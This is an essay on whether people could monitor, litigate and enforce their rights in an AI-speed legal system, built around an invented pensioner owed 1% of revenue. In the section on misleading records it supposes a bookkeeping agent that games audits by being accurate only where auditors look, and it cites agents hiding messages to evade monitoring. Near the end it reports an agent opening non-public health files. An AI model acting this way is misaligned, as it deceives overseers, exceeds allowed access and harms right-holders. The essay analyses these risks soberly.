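# Whether People Could Monitor, Litigate and Enforce Their Rights in a Legal System Run at AI Speed

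## What people must be able to do for a right to protect them

A legal right is a claim that courts and other public authorities will back if necessary, such as a claim to wages for work done, the return of a deposit, or a share of a company's revenue under a contract. People usually receive what they are owed without thinking about the law. When they don't, the right-holder has to find out that something is missing, work out who is responsible and demand it from them. If the demand fails, she needs a tribunal to rule on the claim and someone to enforce the ruling. If she cannot take these steps, the right protects her only for as long as the other side chooses to honour it.

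The American jurist Roscoe Pound wrote in 1910 of "law in books" and "law in action", and lawyers still use the contrast to describe the gap between having a right on paper and being able to use it. Philosophers treat closing that gap as part of the rule of law. *The Rule of Law* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two kinds of access. People need access to the rules, as public knowledge that they can study and plan around, and access to courts and procedures through which they can uphold their rights and settle their disputes. A person can have one kind of access without the other. A tenant may know exactly what her landlord owes her but be unable to afford to sue, or she may have a free tribunal nearby but not know that the landlord owes her anything.

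AI systems have begun to do some of the work of drafting, interpreting and applying law. Some legal scholars and AI researchers now ask what would happen to both kinds of access if AI systems did most of that work.

### From injury to remedy

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) gives the best-known account of how trouble turns into a legal case. Earlier research on disputes had started with appeal courts and slowly worked back towards ordinary life. This paper starts with injuries, most of which never reach a court, and describes three changes that an injury has to go through before it becomes a case.

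"The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes" calls the first step toward a dispute *naming*, when a person comes to see that an experience has harmed her. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a ground for compensation, only once shipyard workers stopped taking it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. *Blaming* follows when the person holds someone else at fault and believes that something might be done about it, even if a remedy is unlikely. *Claiming* is telling the responsible party and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, offers less than she asked for or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute.

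Felstiner and his co-authors suspected that naming an injury is the most important step, but admitted that it is hard to study because asking workers about their symptoms changes what they notice. Citing research from the 1970s, they held that only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes and that most of the rest drop out early. People may miss an injury because of their own habits of mind or because those responsible control the information. Researchers can still find some unnoticed injuries through records. For example, they could identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by going through the loan documents, but this works only if such documents exist and a person can go through them.

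Felstiner and colleagues concluded from this that small claims courts, fee waivers and legal aid help people who already have a dispute, but not those who never noticed their injury. If better-off people notice their injuries more often, cheaper courts could widen the inequality they were meant to reduce. The same caution applies to any AI tool that makes it easier to file a claim.

Kritzer, a scholar of litigation, extends the scheme to lawsuits, which he describes as a series of stages with a barrier between each one and the next. The two barriers that matter for a right-holder complete the path. The first is the *ruling*, in which a tribunal decides the case and, if she wins, orders a remedy such as payment or the reversal of a transaction. The second is *enforcement*, in which someone makes the remedy happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions for a fair ruling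 as an impartial tribunal, representation, a chance to confront the evidence, and reasons that respond to the parties' arguments. Enforcement depends on power as well as procedure, so if the losing side is an AI system stronger than any human, whether it is willing to obey becomes a separate question. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AIs who share a body of law with humans would have reason to uphold it.

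A right-holder must complete every step, so modest losses at each one add up. If she had a 90% chance of completing each of the five steps, independently of the others, she would complete all five about 59% of the time. Cases that fail at the naming step leave no complaint, so nobody counts them.

### A pensioner with one per cent

In an invented case, a pensioner has a contract that gives her 1% of a company's revenue. AI agents run the company. These are AI systems that choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. They make ten million transactions a day, and the company's books understate one in 10,000 of them, or 365,000 a year. The errors leave out about 40,000 dollars of revenue a year, which costs her 400 dollars, or roughly a tenth of a cent per faulty entry.

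A pensioner could lose money through a currency conversion made at the wrong moment, without anyone meaning to cheat her. She would miss the money, but the sum would be too small to pay for much professional help.

| Step | What she has to manage |
|---|---|
| Naming | Notice a shortfall of 400 dollars a year in payments that arrive on time and look normal |
| Blaming | Trace it to the company's books, and rule out slow sales or her own misreading of the contract |
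| Claiming | Put the demand to a person or system with power to pay, before any deadline passes |
| Ruling | If the company refuses, bring the case to a tribunal, and be able to check and challenge its decision |
| Enforcement | Collect the money and get the bookkeeping error corrected, or lose another 400 dollars next year |

With an ordinary family firm on the other side, each of these would be a nuisance. What makes her position harder is the setting.

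### Speed, volume and opacity

In an AI-speed legal system, AI systems do most of the drafting, deciding and enforcing, at a pace and volume that no person can follow unaided. No country has such a system, but *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes several early signs of one. A municipal government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do the same nationally. Some US federal judges have used AI to research case law and draft opinions. Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, expects AI agents to take on several roles at once, following or breaking laws, using contracts and perhaps courts for their own tasks, and writing and enforcing rules.

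There is also pressure to make the law itself faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts answer questions about AI agents slowly, after the fact, and in isolation from the digital systems where the conduct took place. It proposes registering each agent to an identifiable legal person and having software check each act, as it happens, against machine-readable legal instruments. The design has not yet been trialled, but it shows how an AI-speed legal system could come about for respectable reasons, since rules that a court applies two years later do little to restrain an agent that acts a thousand times a second. The paper calls for "legal legibility", meaning a legal system's capacity to recognise and regulate what machines do. It is a separate matter whether the law is legible to an ordinary person, such as a pensioner, meaning that she can understand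 a rule, contract or ruling in the time she has.

Three obstacles stand in her way in such a system. *Speed* means that things become final before she can react. *Volume* means that there is more than she can read. *Opacity* means that she cannot check whether a record, contract or ruling is correct. The three tend to occur together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions them together when it warns that AI labour will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". The phrase refers to the economy, but it fits law as well. The obstacles are still worth distinguishing, because removing one leaves the other two in place.

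Even if the process were slowed to give the pensioner a full year to contest each day's account, she could not check them all. One day's account holds ten million entries, and reading them at one per second, without sleep, would take her almost 116 days, while the accounts for the following days piled up. The entries are also in a format that the company's agents use among themselves, and nothing in them lets her match an entry to a real sale.

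Even a short statement can be hard to check. Suppose a company owes a woman a percentage of revenue and sends her a single line each month with the revenue, her percentage and the payment. She can read it in ten seconds, but she cannot see where the revenue figure came from, and the contract treats her as having accepted it one minute after it arrives.

Even if every entry were in plain English with the customer's receipt attached, so that a schoolchild could check any one of them, the customer could not check them all in time. Ten million arrive each day, and her right to object to them lapses at midnight.

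Removing one obstacle can create another. A summary makes a long record quicker to read, but a person who cannot check it against the original entries cannot tell whether it is accurate. A document can be opaque in two ways that are easy to confuse. A person may be unable to understand it, or she may understand it but be unable to verify it. A clearly written ruling can rest on a false record, and clearer writing would not help her discover that.

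### Law that people cannot follow

Kulveit and colleagues discuss the legal system as part of a much larger argument about economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and spend, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and judgment. Officials interpret rules and use discretion, and police and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI systems take over that work, people lose this less visible source of influence, even where elections and courts formally remain.

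The argument about law is that AI systems drafting and interpreting legislation might produce rules suited to machines, since machines would be reading them. In its more extreme scenarios, people live under rules that they "cannot meaningfully comprehend or navigate without AI assistance" and so stop taking part in the legal system as independent agents. This could happen without anyone deciding to shut people out. The argument is conditional, and its treatment of law is brief. It starts from the fact that AI systems already help to draft contracts and analyse legal documents.

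Kolt's version is more specific, because he measures AI-made law against an established list of what law needs in order to be law. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out the list in *The Morality of Law*, first published in 1964. He drew its eight requirements from the story of King Rex, who wants to be a great lawgiver but repeatedly fails. *Declaring Law* (Harmon 2025) summarizes them. Laws must be general, public, clear, reasonably stable and possible to obey. They must apply only to later conduct and must not contradict one another, and officials must apply them as declared.

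Fuller thought that these eight requirements had moral weight, because governing by rules assumes that people are responsible agents who can understand a rule and follow it. When a ruler gives up that assumption, he wrote, "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him". The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the requirements were only rules of efficiency, and that a competent poisoner could follow similar ones. Their disagreement matters little to a right-holder, because even on Hart's reading a rule that badly fails the requirements guides nobody.

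Kolt sees four ways in which AI lawmaking could fail it:

- Rules could change so fast that people cannot know what the law is at a given time, which would destroy its stability.
- Judicial opinions could rest on reasoning, or even languages, that only AI systems can decipher. The law would then stop being intelligible.
- A standard of care could demand precautions against more risks than any human could track, so that people could not comply however hard they tried.
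- Rules that adapt in real time would lack generality and publicity. Kolt would not call these law at all; he regards them as arbitrary power.

He writes "could" throughout and says that his account mixes description with speculation. His closest present-day example is online communities of AI agents, where he reports that adaptive rules already exist. He grants in a note that AI systems might make law more consistent, which Fuller would have counted as a gain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on interpreting contracts, is more hopeful. It predicts fewer disputes about what contracts mean, because AI would make outcomes easier to foresee and parties settle when they can foresee the outcome. That forecast assumes that lawyers keep the machines working as their agents.

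Fuller had enacted rules in mind, and a contract with one pensioner is hardly general, but most of his list still applies to her. She needs terms that she can know, that don't change and that the company follows. Her loss of 400 dollars is a private version of a failure that Kolt leaves off his list of four, the gap between the declared rule and what those who apply it do. A plain and stable contract would not close that gap.

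Human authorities, with limited attention and staff, catch only some breaches of law. AI agents might catch every one, and Kolt fears that people who want to challenge a bad law would be penalized before a court had heard them. A right-holder may welcome complete enforcement, because agents that missed nothing would also find the thousand faulty entries a day. But the agents would have to be looking for them, and Kolt notes that the companies that build such agents could direct them to enforce some laws and neglect others. He also expects a few base models (the large trained systems on which developers build agents) to underlie most legal AI. An agent that drafts rules and an agent that decides cases under them may then have the same biases and make the same mistakes, so the right-holder could rely less on their agreement than on that of two independent lawyers.

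### Today's law as the measure

No legal system exists in which citizens simply read the statutes and sue when wronged, so a legal system run at AI speed should not be judged against one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that much modern law is necessarily technical and that lay people often need professional advice to know what it requires. Many people cannot afford that advice. Kulveit and his co-authors mention that people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system, which weakens their complaint about needing AI to do so.

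Human helpers have not reliably been on the client's side either. Felstiner and colleagues described lawyers as gatekeepers who often shape disputes to suit themselves. They drew on Stewart Macaulay's study of consumers who took complaints about faulty products to lawyers. The lawyers typically persuaded them that the grievance was minor, hopeless or not worth the trouble, sometimes to avoid offending businesses that might become clients. An AI system with the same faults would be no worse for clients than these lawyers were.

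Montesquieu defended legal complexity in the eighteenth century, observing that despots like simple laws they can apply at once and that slow, fussy procedure protects people's property and honour. Some of what makes today's law hard to use is there to benefit right-holders.

Kolt raises a related objection to his own argument. Corporations and governments have had powers beyond any individual's for centuries, and human law has had to deal with them. He calls the law's record "mixed", which seems fair. If the pensioner were dealing with an ordinary large company today, she would receive a yearly statement that she could not audit, and few lawyers would take on a claim for 400 dollars. She would very likely lose the money under present law too.

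Somebody can still read the law today, which is an advantage people could lose. On some accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule of law requires that professionals, at least, can get a reliable picture of what the law demands at a given time. Accountants can open a company's books, and an appeal judge can follow a trial judge's reasons and find the mistake. What one person finds can then reach others who never looked. Felstiner and his co-authors recount that a woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. They had needed to see one case that someone had understood and won before they spoke up.

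Requiring the pensioner to read the accounts herself is too strict a test, because she could not do it today. A fairer test is whether a person or machine she could turn to can check them in time for an objection to count, for less than the 400 dollars at stake, and whether she has reason to trust the answer.

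## Knowing what was agreed and noticing a breach

A person can notice a breach only if she has some idea of what the other side owes her. For most people, that information is in a contract somebody else wrote. Researchers who studied one kind of standard contract found that almost nobody looks at it.

### Who reads the terms

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. One or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that governs the use of the program, and most of those read only a small part of it.

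In a 2009 working paper with a slightly smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues had data on every page that 45,091 households visited during one month and how long they stayed there. They generously counted anyone who kept a licence open for a single second as having looked at it. Even so, only 0.1% or 0.2% of shoppers looked at one, however strictly they defined a shopper.

Scholars agreed that most people don't read the small print, but disagreed about whether this mattered. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a minority of careful buyers can protect everyone else. A seller who can't tell careful buyers from careless ones must offer both the same terms, and those terms have to be decent if enough careful buyers would otherwise walk away. In one of their illustrations, a third of buyers shopping around was enough. Scholars and some judges have used this argument against regulating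 standard contracts.

One or two readers in 1,000 are too few to make sellers improve their terms, at least for software. Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a seller to add one term that buyers like, a promise of maintenance and support, and found that the seller would lose less money by leaving it out, even if every customer who reads went elsewhere. They thought this would probably hold even if readers were ten or a hundred times as common. They did not conclude that the terms were unfair, since a seller may also worry about its reputation. Shoppers opened the licence more often when they had more reason to be suspicious, such as when the company was small or the product was free.

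This evidence is more than ten years old and comes from ordinary retail purchases. A pensioner whose income depends on one contract has far more reason to read it. The 2014 paper's explanation probably still holds, though. Shoppers could open a licence online with almost no effort, so the paper attributes their failure to read it to the effort of reading and understanding the text. AI systems reduce that effort. If most shoppers had one read the terms for them, careful buyers could become the majority, and Schwartz and Wilde's mechanism might start to work.

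Buyers who check their contracts would still protect those who don't only if sellers could not tell the two groups apart. A company whose software drafts a separate contract for each customer could give good terms to people whose AI systems check them and worse terms to everyone else. If the pensioner with 1% of a company's revenue has a contract unlike anyone else's, other customers' checks do not protect her.

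### Cheaper drafting and cheaper lawsuits

AI also makes contracts cheaper to write, which may lead to longer ones. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, cites one study in which AI sped up legal tasks by 12% to 32% and another in which it raised law students' productivity by as much as 130%. He agrees that this could make contracts more complete but doubts that it necessarily will.

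*AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) uses an economic model to explain how much a contract will cover. Suppose Quincy is buying a used van from Genevieve. They could agree now who pays if the battery dies, or leave the question open and argue about it later. Each further clause costs a bit more to write than the last and prevents a less likely or less serious quarrel, so Quincy stops when the next clause would cost more than it saves. If AI makes every clause cheaper to write, he adds more clauses and the contract covers more possible disputes.

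But AI also makes trial lawyers cheaper. A clause is worth writing because it avoids a lawsuit, so when lawsuits cost less, the clause saves less and Quincy may leave it out. Thompson calls these the contracting effect and the litigation effect, and he considers the net result unclear. In the 2024 paper he expects fuller contracts for commercial property and large construction projects, where any gap can be expensive. He expects less complete contracts for mass consumer goods and for markets in which most participants are retired. He reasons that the cost of each further clause rises slowly in these markets, so people leave out many clauses when the value of clauses falls slightly. If he is right, the pensioner is more likely to get a vague contract than a long one.

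"Hyperlaw" itself is about courts. It argues that cheaper trials make people less willing to settle, so more cases reach judgment and judges get more chances to change precedent. In an invented example, Quincy claims 1,000 dollars from Genevieve. He thinks he has a 60% chance of winning, and she thinks he has a 45% chance. If a trial costs each of them 200 dollars, he expects to end up with 400 and she expects to lose 650, so any settlement between those figures suits both. If the cost falls to 50 dollars each, he wants at least 550 and she will pay no more than 500, so they go to court.

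The result depends on the two sides disagreeing about who would win. If both had consulted the same reliable forecast, they would have settled however cheap the trial was. *Generative Gap Filling* based its prediction of fewer disputes on such forecasts, whereas Thompson focuses on cost. Both effects could be real, and nobody yet knows which is larger. Thompson expects faster change mainly in the law of accidents and other harms between people who have no contract, and he acknowledges that overloaded courts might raise their fees and stop the process.

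Faster precedent would matter to a right-holder because precedent changes what her contract means without changing its words. She could read the contract carefully in January and find in December that a court had given one of its standard phrases a new meaning. Thompson's model does not predict that the parties will revise the contract more often. Faster drafting may well lead to more frequent revisions too, since a company that can rewrite its terms in seconds has little reason to wait for an annual update. Judges have already faced the question of whether a customer has to accept such changes, in a case about contracts made by software.

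### When software contracts with software

Until recently, a person wrote every contract, even if nobody read it. Now two automated systems can exchange an offer and acceptance before any person knows that a contract exists. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes, which have legal force only in countries that enact them. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to governments that December (UNCITRAL, 2025).

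Its main rule is that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed or intervened in its making. Nor is it invalid merely because its terms are in computer code or depend on data that keeps changing. The parties can agree on how to decide who counts as having taken an automated step. If they haven't, it is whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome surprised them.

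An exception covers surprises that the other side should have spotted. Suppose a shop's pricing program offers a car for one dollar. The buyer can't rely on the offer if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. The parties can agree to drop this protection.

These rules make it easier for the pensioner to know whom to blame. If the company's bookkeeping agent leaves out a sale, another article of the Model Law stops the company from avoiding its duty to pay her by blaming the software, unless some other law allows it. The rules do less to help her find out what was agreed. She could be bound by a contract written in code she cannot read, with a payment that depends on a data feed she has never seen. The Model Law gives her no right to a readable version, and it leaves each country's other laws to decide what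 a company must disclose about its system.

Work on standard terms has started with dealings between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) was drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL. In May 2026 it was still a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved.

### Thirteen trades in the middle of the night

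In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a bargain between two programs that no person would have made. As far as the judges knew, this was the first case about algorithmic trading in which anyone had raised the defence of a one-sided mistake.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Its own program did about 98% of the market-making there, posting offers to buy and sell so that other traders always had someone to deal with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to this program. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges and stopped posting offers. No warning appeared, because such warnings were switched off.

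Over the next six days, offers to trade ether for bitcoin, two cryptocurrencies, dwindled. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the few left that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It started buying ether for them at the best price available. That price soon came from B2C2, a trading firm whose own program had also run short of market prices. Maxime Boonen, who wrote the program, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it would keep running in this situation.

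The two programs made 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The next day, people at Quoine saw what had happened and reversed the trades, although under Quoine's terms a filled order was "irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld that result by four to one.

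Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known of the mistake but acted unconscionably. Programs don't know anything in the relevant sense, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine. The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made, and what anyone running it knew. They asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or had reason to know that only a trader who had made a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that.

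Boonen had not. The trial judge found that he mainly wanted to keep his program running and protect his firm in strange market conditions, and that he thought trades at that price unlikely. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so by then he plainly knew something had gone wrong. The majority considered this too late to count because the contracts already existed.

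They also held that the two customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because it concerned how the exchange would work that night rather than a term of the contract. The price was exactly what the two programs, working as designed, had produced.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this artificial. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades and the state of the market, and Boonen's own email showed the answer. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade by machine and had not reserved a right to review the results. The majority's rule makes completed trades dependable, and a firm that dislikes it can write a right of review into its contracts. A private person on a company's standard terms can't do that, so she needs Mance's test more if an AI agent bargains for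 her while she sleeps.

The ruling is also difficult to apply to today's AI agents. Both programs in the case were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and the judges relied on this when they inferred the programmer's intentions from the trades. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents based on language models as prone to fabricating answers and sensitive to small changes in wording. The developers' intentions when they trained such a model are weak evidence about a contract it made a year later. The UNCITRAL Model Law covers both kinds of system, and its exception for surprises does not mention programmers. But it doesn't specify at what moment the other side's knowledge counts, the point that divided the Singapore judges.

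All five judges agreed that a warning on Quoine's website was not part of its contract with users. Quoine had posted a statement about risks in March 2017, which warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Its terms allowed it to make changes "with or without providing notice", but the judges held that users had to have reasonable means of knowing that a term had changed and what the change was, so that they could decide whether to stay.

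That is a valuable protection for someone whose contract keeps changing, though it may fail when there are too many changes to follow. A company that sends a customer accurate notice of each of 5,000 small amendments has arguably told her everything without leaving her any better informed. The judges also based the duty partly on the wording of Quoine's clauses, so another company could try to avoid the duty with firmer language.

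### Four ways to watch for a breach

Even if the pensioner knows her terms, she still has to monitor whether the company keeps to them. She has roughly four ways to do this: wait until a loss is large enough to see, read every record, check a sample, or have a program do the checking.

Waiting for errors to become noticeable takes no effort and works well for big ones. People noticed the thirteen trades within hours because the price was absurd and two accounts had fallen below zero. A price 2% too high might have gone unnoticed for years. The pensioner loses 33 dollars a month, and if her payments normally vary by more than that with the company's sales, she will never notice. People can't read everything when there are ten million entries a day.

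Sampling looks like the sensible compromise, and a short formula shows how well it does. Let *q* be the chance that a single check turns up a false entry. The chance that the check turns up nothing is 1 − *q*, and the chance that *n* checks in a row turn up nothing is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one find is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

This assumes that she picks entries at random from the whole set. One entry in 10,000 is false, so *q* is 0.0001. If she checks 20 a day for a year, *n* is 7,300, and she has about a 52% chance of finding at least one false entry. This also assumes that she recognises a false entry when she sees it, but it may look much like a true one. If she recognises only one in ten, *q* falls to 0.00001 and her chance falls to about 7%.

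| Entries checked in a year | Chance of a find if she recognises every false entry | Chance if she recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7,300 (20 a day) | 52% | 7% |
| 30,000 (82 a day) | 95% | 26% |
| 300,000 (822 a day) | Almost certain | 95% |

If each entry takes a minute to check, checking 20 a day would take her about 122 hours a year and recover at most 400 dollars. At the volume in the last row, checking would take her almost 14 hours a day.

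Even if she found one false entry, it would prove a loss of only about a tenth of a cent, and the company could reply that every large set of books contains a mistake. To claim the full 400 dollars, she would have to show how common the errors are, which takes many more checks than finding one. If she recognises every false entry she checks, about 250,000 random checks should turn up 25, give or take five. That would let her estimate the error rate to within about 20%.

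Sampling is more effective when people share the work. If 1,000 people held shares in the same revenue and each checked 20 random entries a day, together they would check 7.3 million a year. They should find about 730 false entries, again if they recognise them. But most of them would find one or none, and would have no reason to think a single false entry important until somebody combined the results.

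### What a checking program needs

A program can read all ten million daily entries, so volume is no longer the obstacle, but the program makes errors of its own. Suppose 1,000 of the entries are false, and the program catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags one correct entry in 1,000. Each day it would report 990 real errors and almost 10,000 false alarms, so only about one warning in eleven would be real. A person or another program would have to sort them.

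A better design would compare the total that customers paid into the company's bank accounts, adjusted for refunds and late payments, with the revenue in the books. The missing 40,000 dollars a year would then show up without anyone having to judge individual entries. For that she needs access to records that the company does not control. Even a cleverer program might find nothing if it read only the company's books, because they could be internally consistent.

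In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Thompson mentions two costs besides drafting that keep contracts incomplete: verifying afterwards what happened and enforcing one's right. He thought generative AI was unlikely to reduce either, because its strength was producing text. That was a fair view of the AI systems he had in mind, but newer agents can work through databases and run calculations, so verifying figures has probably become much cheaper where the figures are available. His doubt still applies when the figures are unavailable.

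A checking program can add up the sales reliably, but whether a discounted sale to a sister company counts as "revenue" under the pensioner's contract is a legal question, and she can't easily tell if the program has answered it correctly. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can test the output and errors show up quickly. They give law as an example of a field where agents struggle, because it takes a qualified practitioner to say whether an answer is right.

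### Records arranged to mislead

The sampling figures assumed that errors were scattered through the books by accident, but someone may have arranged the records to hide them. In the formula, *q* is the share of entries that are false multiplied by the chance of recognising a false one. A company, or an AI agent that keeps its books, can lower *q* without removing any false entries by attaching a convincing receipt to each. The chance of recognising a false entry then drops towards zero, and checking even a hundred times as many entries would do little to help her find one.

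Some losses leave no false entry in the books. If the company makes a sale and never records it, she could check all ten million entries and find nothing wrong. She would have to start with a customer who remembers paying and look for that payment in the books.

If the company picks the entries for her to inspect, it will presumably pick good ones. Even if she picks them herself, it could prepare the supporting documents after it learns which ones she wants. For the sample to be reliable, the company must first finalize its records in a form it can't alter without detection, and someone else must then draw the entries at random.

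No person has to plan any of this. Developers might reward a bookkeeping agent for passing audits, and it could learn to be accurate mainly where auditors look. The failures that concern Reid and colleagues include agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages to each other inside ordinary-looking communication, and oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can step in. They present these as risks to manage and give no measured rate of failure. Their report is mainly for the organisations that deploy agents, and an outsider such as the pensioner has even less control than those organisations over how such a system keeps its records.

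### A cost that only the failed messages revealed

Financial markets have produced many tiny losses that the usual records could not show. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, offers to trade it elsewhere may be out of date for an instant. Fast traders race to accept those offers before their owners can cancel them. Economists call this latency arbitrage. The writer Michael Lewis declared the market "rigged", a lobbyist for high-speed traders called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, and for years nobody had the data to measure the problem.

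Researchers could not tell from the usual market data when traders had raced to accept the same offer. Those data record only offers added or cancelled and trades completed. A trader who tries to accept an offer too late leaves no record in them, so a race looks like an ordinary trade. The exchange itself, however, keeps every message it receives, along with its replies telling losers that they were too late.

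For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained those messages from the London Stock Exchange through a request under British financial services law. The messages covered all the shares in the FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The sample came to 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, an NBER summary of the research.

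The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about two pounds. Races made up about 22% of the trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that, for investors as a whole, the races work like a tax of about 0.005% on trading, or 50 pence on a trade of 10,000 pounds. Market rules that ended the races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at stake in the world's share markets at around five billion dollars a year. The worldwide figure is a large extrapolation from nine weeks on one exchange, but the measurements in London are direct.

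The study is evidence of how hard losses can be to notice, though none of this was a breach of contract and the study does not accuse the winners of breaking the law. The investors who lost a few pence each time had no reason to look for the races, and could not have found them in the ordinary data anyway. Like the books with the unrecorded sale, those data were accurate but left out what mattered. Three economists had to analyse the full record, which could be obtained only through a legal power, and their paper came out six years after the trades. An analysis that slow would come far too late for a person with one day to object to her account.

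Some breaches cause no financial loss that would alert the right-holder. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Opening a file does not remove it or change anyone's balance, so a person whose information was in such a file would depend on whoever keeps the access logs to find the intrusion and tell her. If her time to complain runs from the day the agent opened the file, it may expire before she learns of the intrusion.

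## Bringing a claim before a court or tribunal

If the pensioner discovers that the company owes her 400 dollars and it refuses to pay, she has to decide whether to sue. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of winning. The claim is worth 240 dollars to her on average (60% of 400). If a lawyer and court fees cost her 1,500 dollars that she won't get back, she should expect to lose 1,260 dollars by suing. If an AI system prepares the case and the total cost is 50 dollars, she should expect to gain 190 dollars.

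A ruling might also make the company fix its books, which would save her 400 dollars every year. Over seven years, a 60% chance of that is worth 1,680 dollars, just enough to justify the expensive lawsuit. In countries where the loser pays both sides' costs, if each side spends 1,500 dollars, she pays nothing when she wins and 3,000 dollars when she loses. If the ruling awards her only one year's money, she then loses 960 dollars on average. All of these figures assume that the company pays up after losing.

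### Where she could take it

A lawsuit is only one way to pursue the money. The details differ between countries, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Route | Who can use it | Cost to her | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Anyone with a legal claim; small claims courts cap the amount | A modest fee in a small claims court, often thousands with a lawyer | Months, or years for a large case | She must prove her case; ordinary courts can order the company to hand over records, but small claims courts do less of this |
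| Arbitration (a private decision-maker) | People whose contract provides for it, or who agree to it later | A filing fee, though the company may bear most of the cost | Usually months | She must prove her case, often with less power to obtain records and little chance of appeal |
| Complaint to a regulator or ombudsman | Anyone whose complaint falls within its remit | Usually free | Months or years, depending on its priorities | She needs little to start, and the authority can often demand records |
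| Group action | People with similar claims and a lawyer or funder willing to back them | Often nothing in advance, but a share of any award | Usually years | The group must also show that its claims have enough in common |

The pensioner could take her 400-dollar claim to a small claims court, which is cheap and quick, but that kind of court is the least likely to make the company produce its bank records, which would be her best evidence. A regulator could get them, if it were willing to pursue one customer's 400-dollar loss. Naming the right defendant can take evidence too. Blycha and colleagues expect ordinary legal procedure to do badly at tracing an AI agent's act back to the person who is liable for it, though the pensioner at least knows which company signed her contract.

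Group actions exist for this sort of claim. If 1,000 people had each lost 400 dollars in the same way, and one lawsuit for all of them cost 150,000 dollars, each would pay 150 dollars for a claim worth 240 dollars. Joining a group action is harder for someone whose contract is unlike anyone else's, because the company can argue that her case raises different questions.

The contract may also rule out a group action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a couple who objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. Their contract required arbitration and forbade group claims. California's courts treated such bans as unfair, but the Supreme Court held by five to four that federal law overrode them. Hardly anyone would go to arbitration alone over $30 while it takes a person's time. If an AI system could handle the claim for $1, the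 ban on group claims would matter much less.

### How many people get a hearing now

Most people who have a legal problem today don't bring it before a court or tribunal. In the United States, people accused of a crime get a lawyer if they can't afford one, but people who could lose a home or a job in a civil case generally don't (Legal Services Corporation, 2022). The corporation, which funds civil legal aid, announced in *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap* that low-income Americans got inadequate legal help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

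That figure comes from a 2022 survey of about 5,000 adults. *The Justice Gap Report* (2022) also reports that 46% of those who had not sought help for some problem gave cost as a reason, and that 53% of low-income Americans doubted they could find a lawyer they could afford. Cheaper help would presumably reach some of these people, but not those who never saw their problem as legal.

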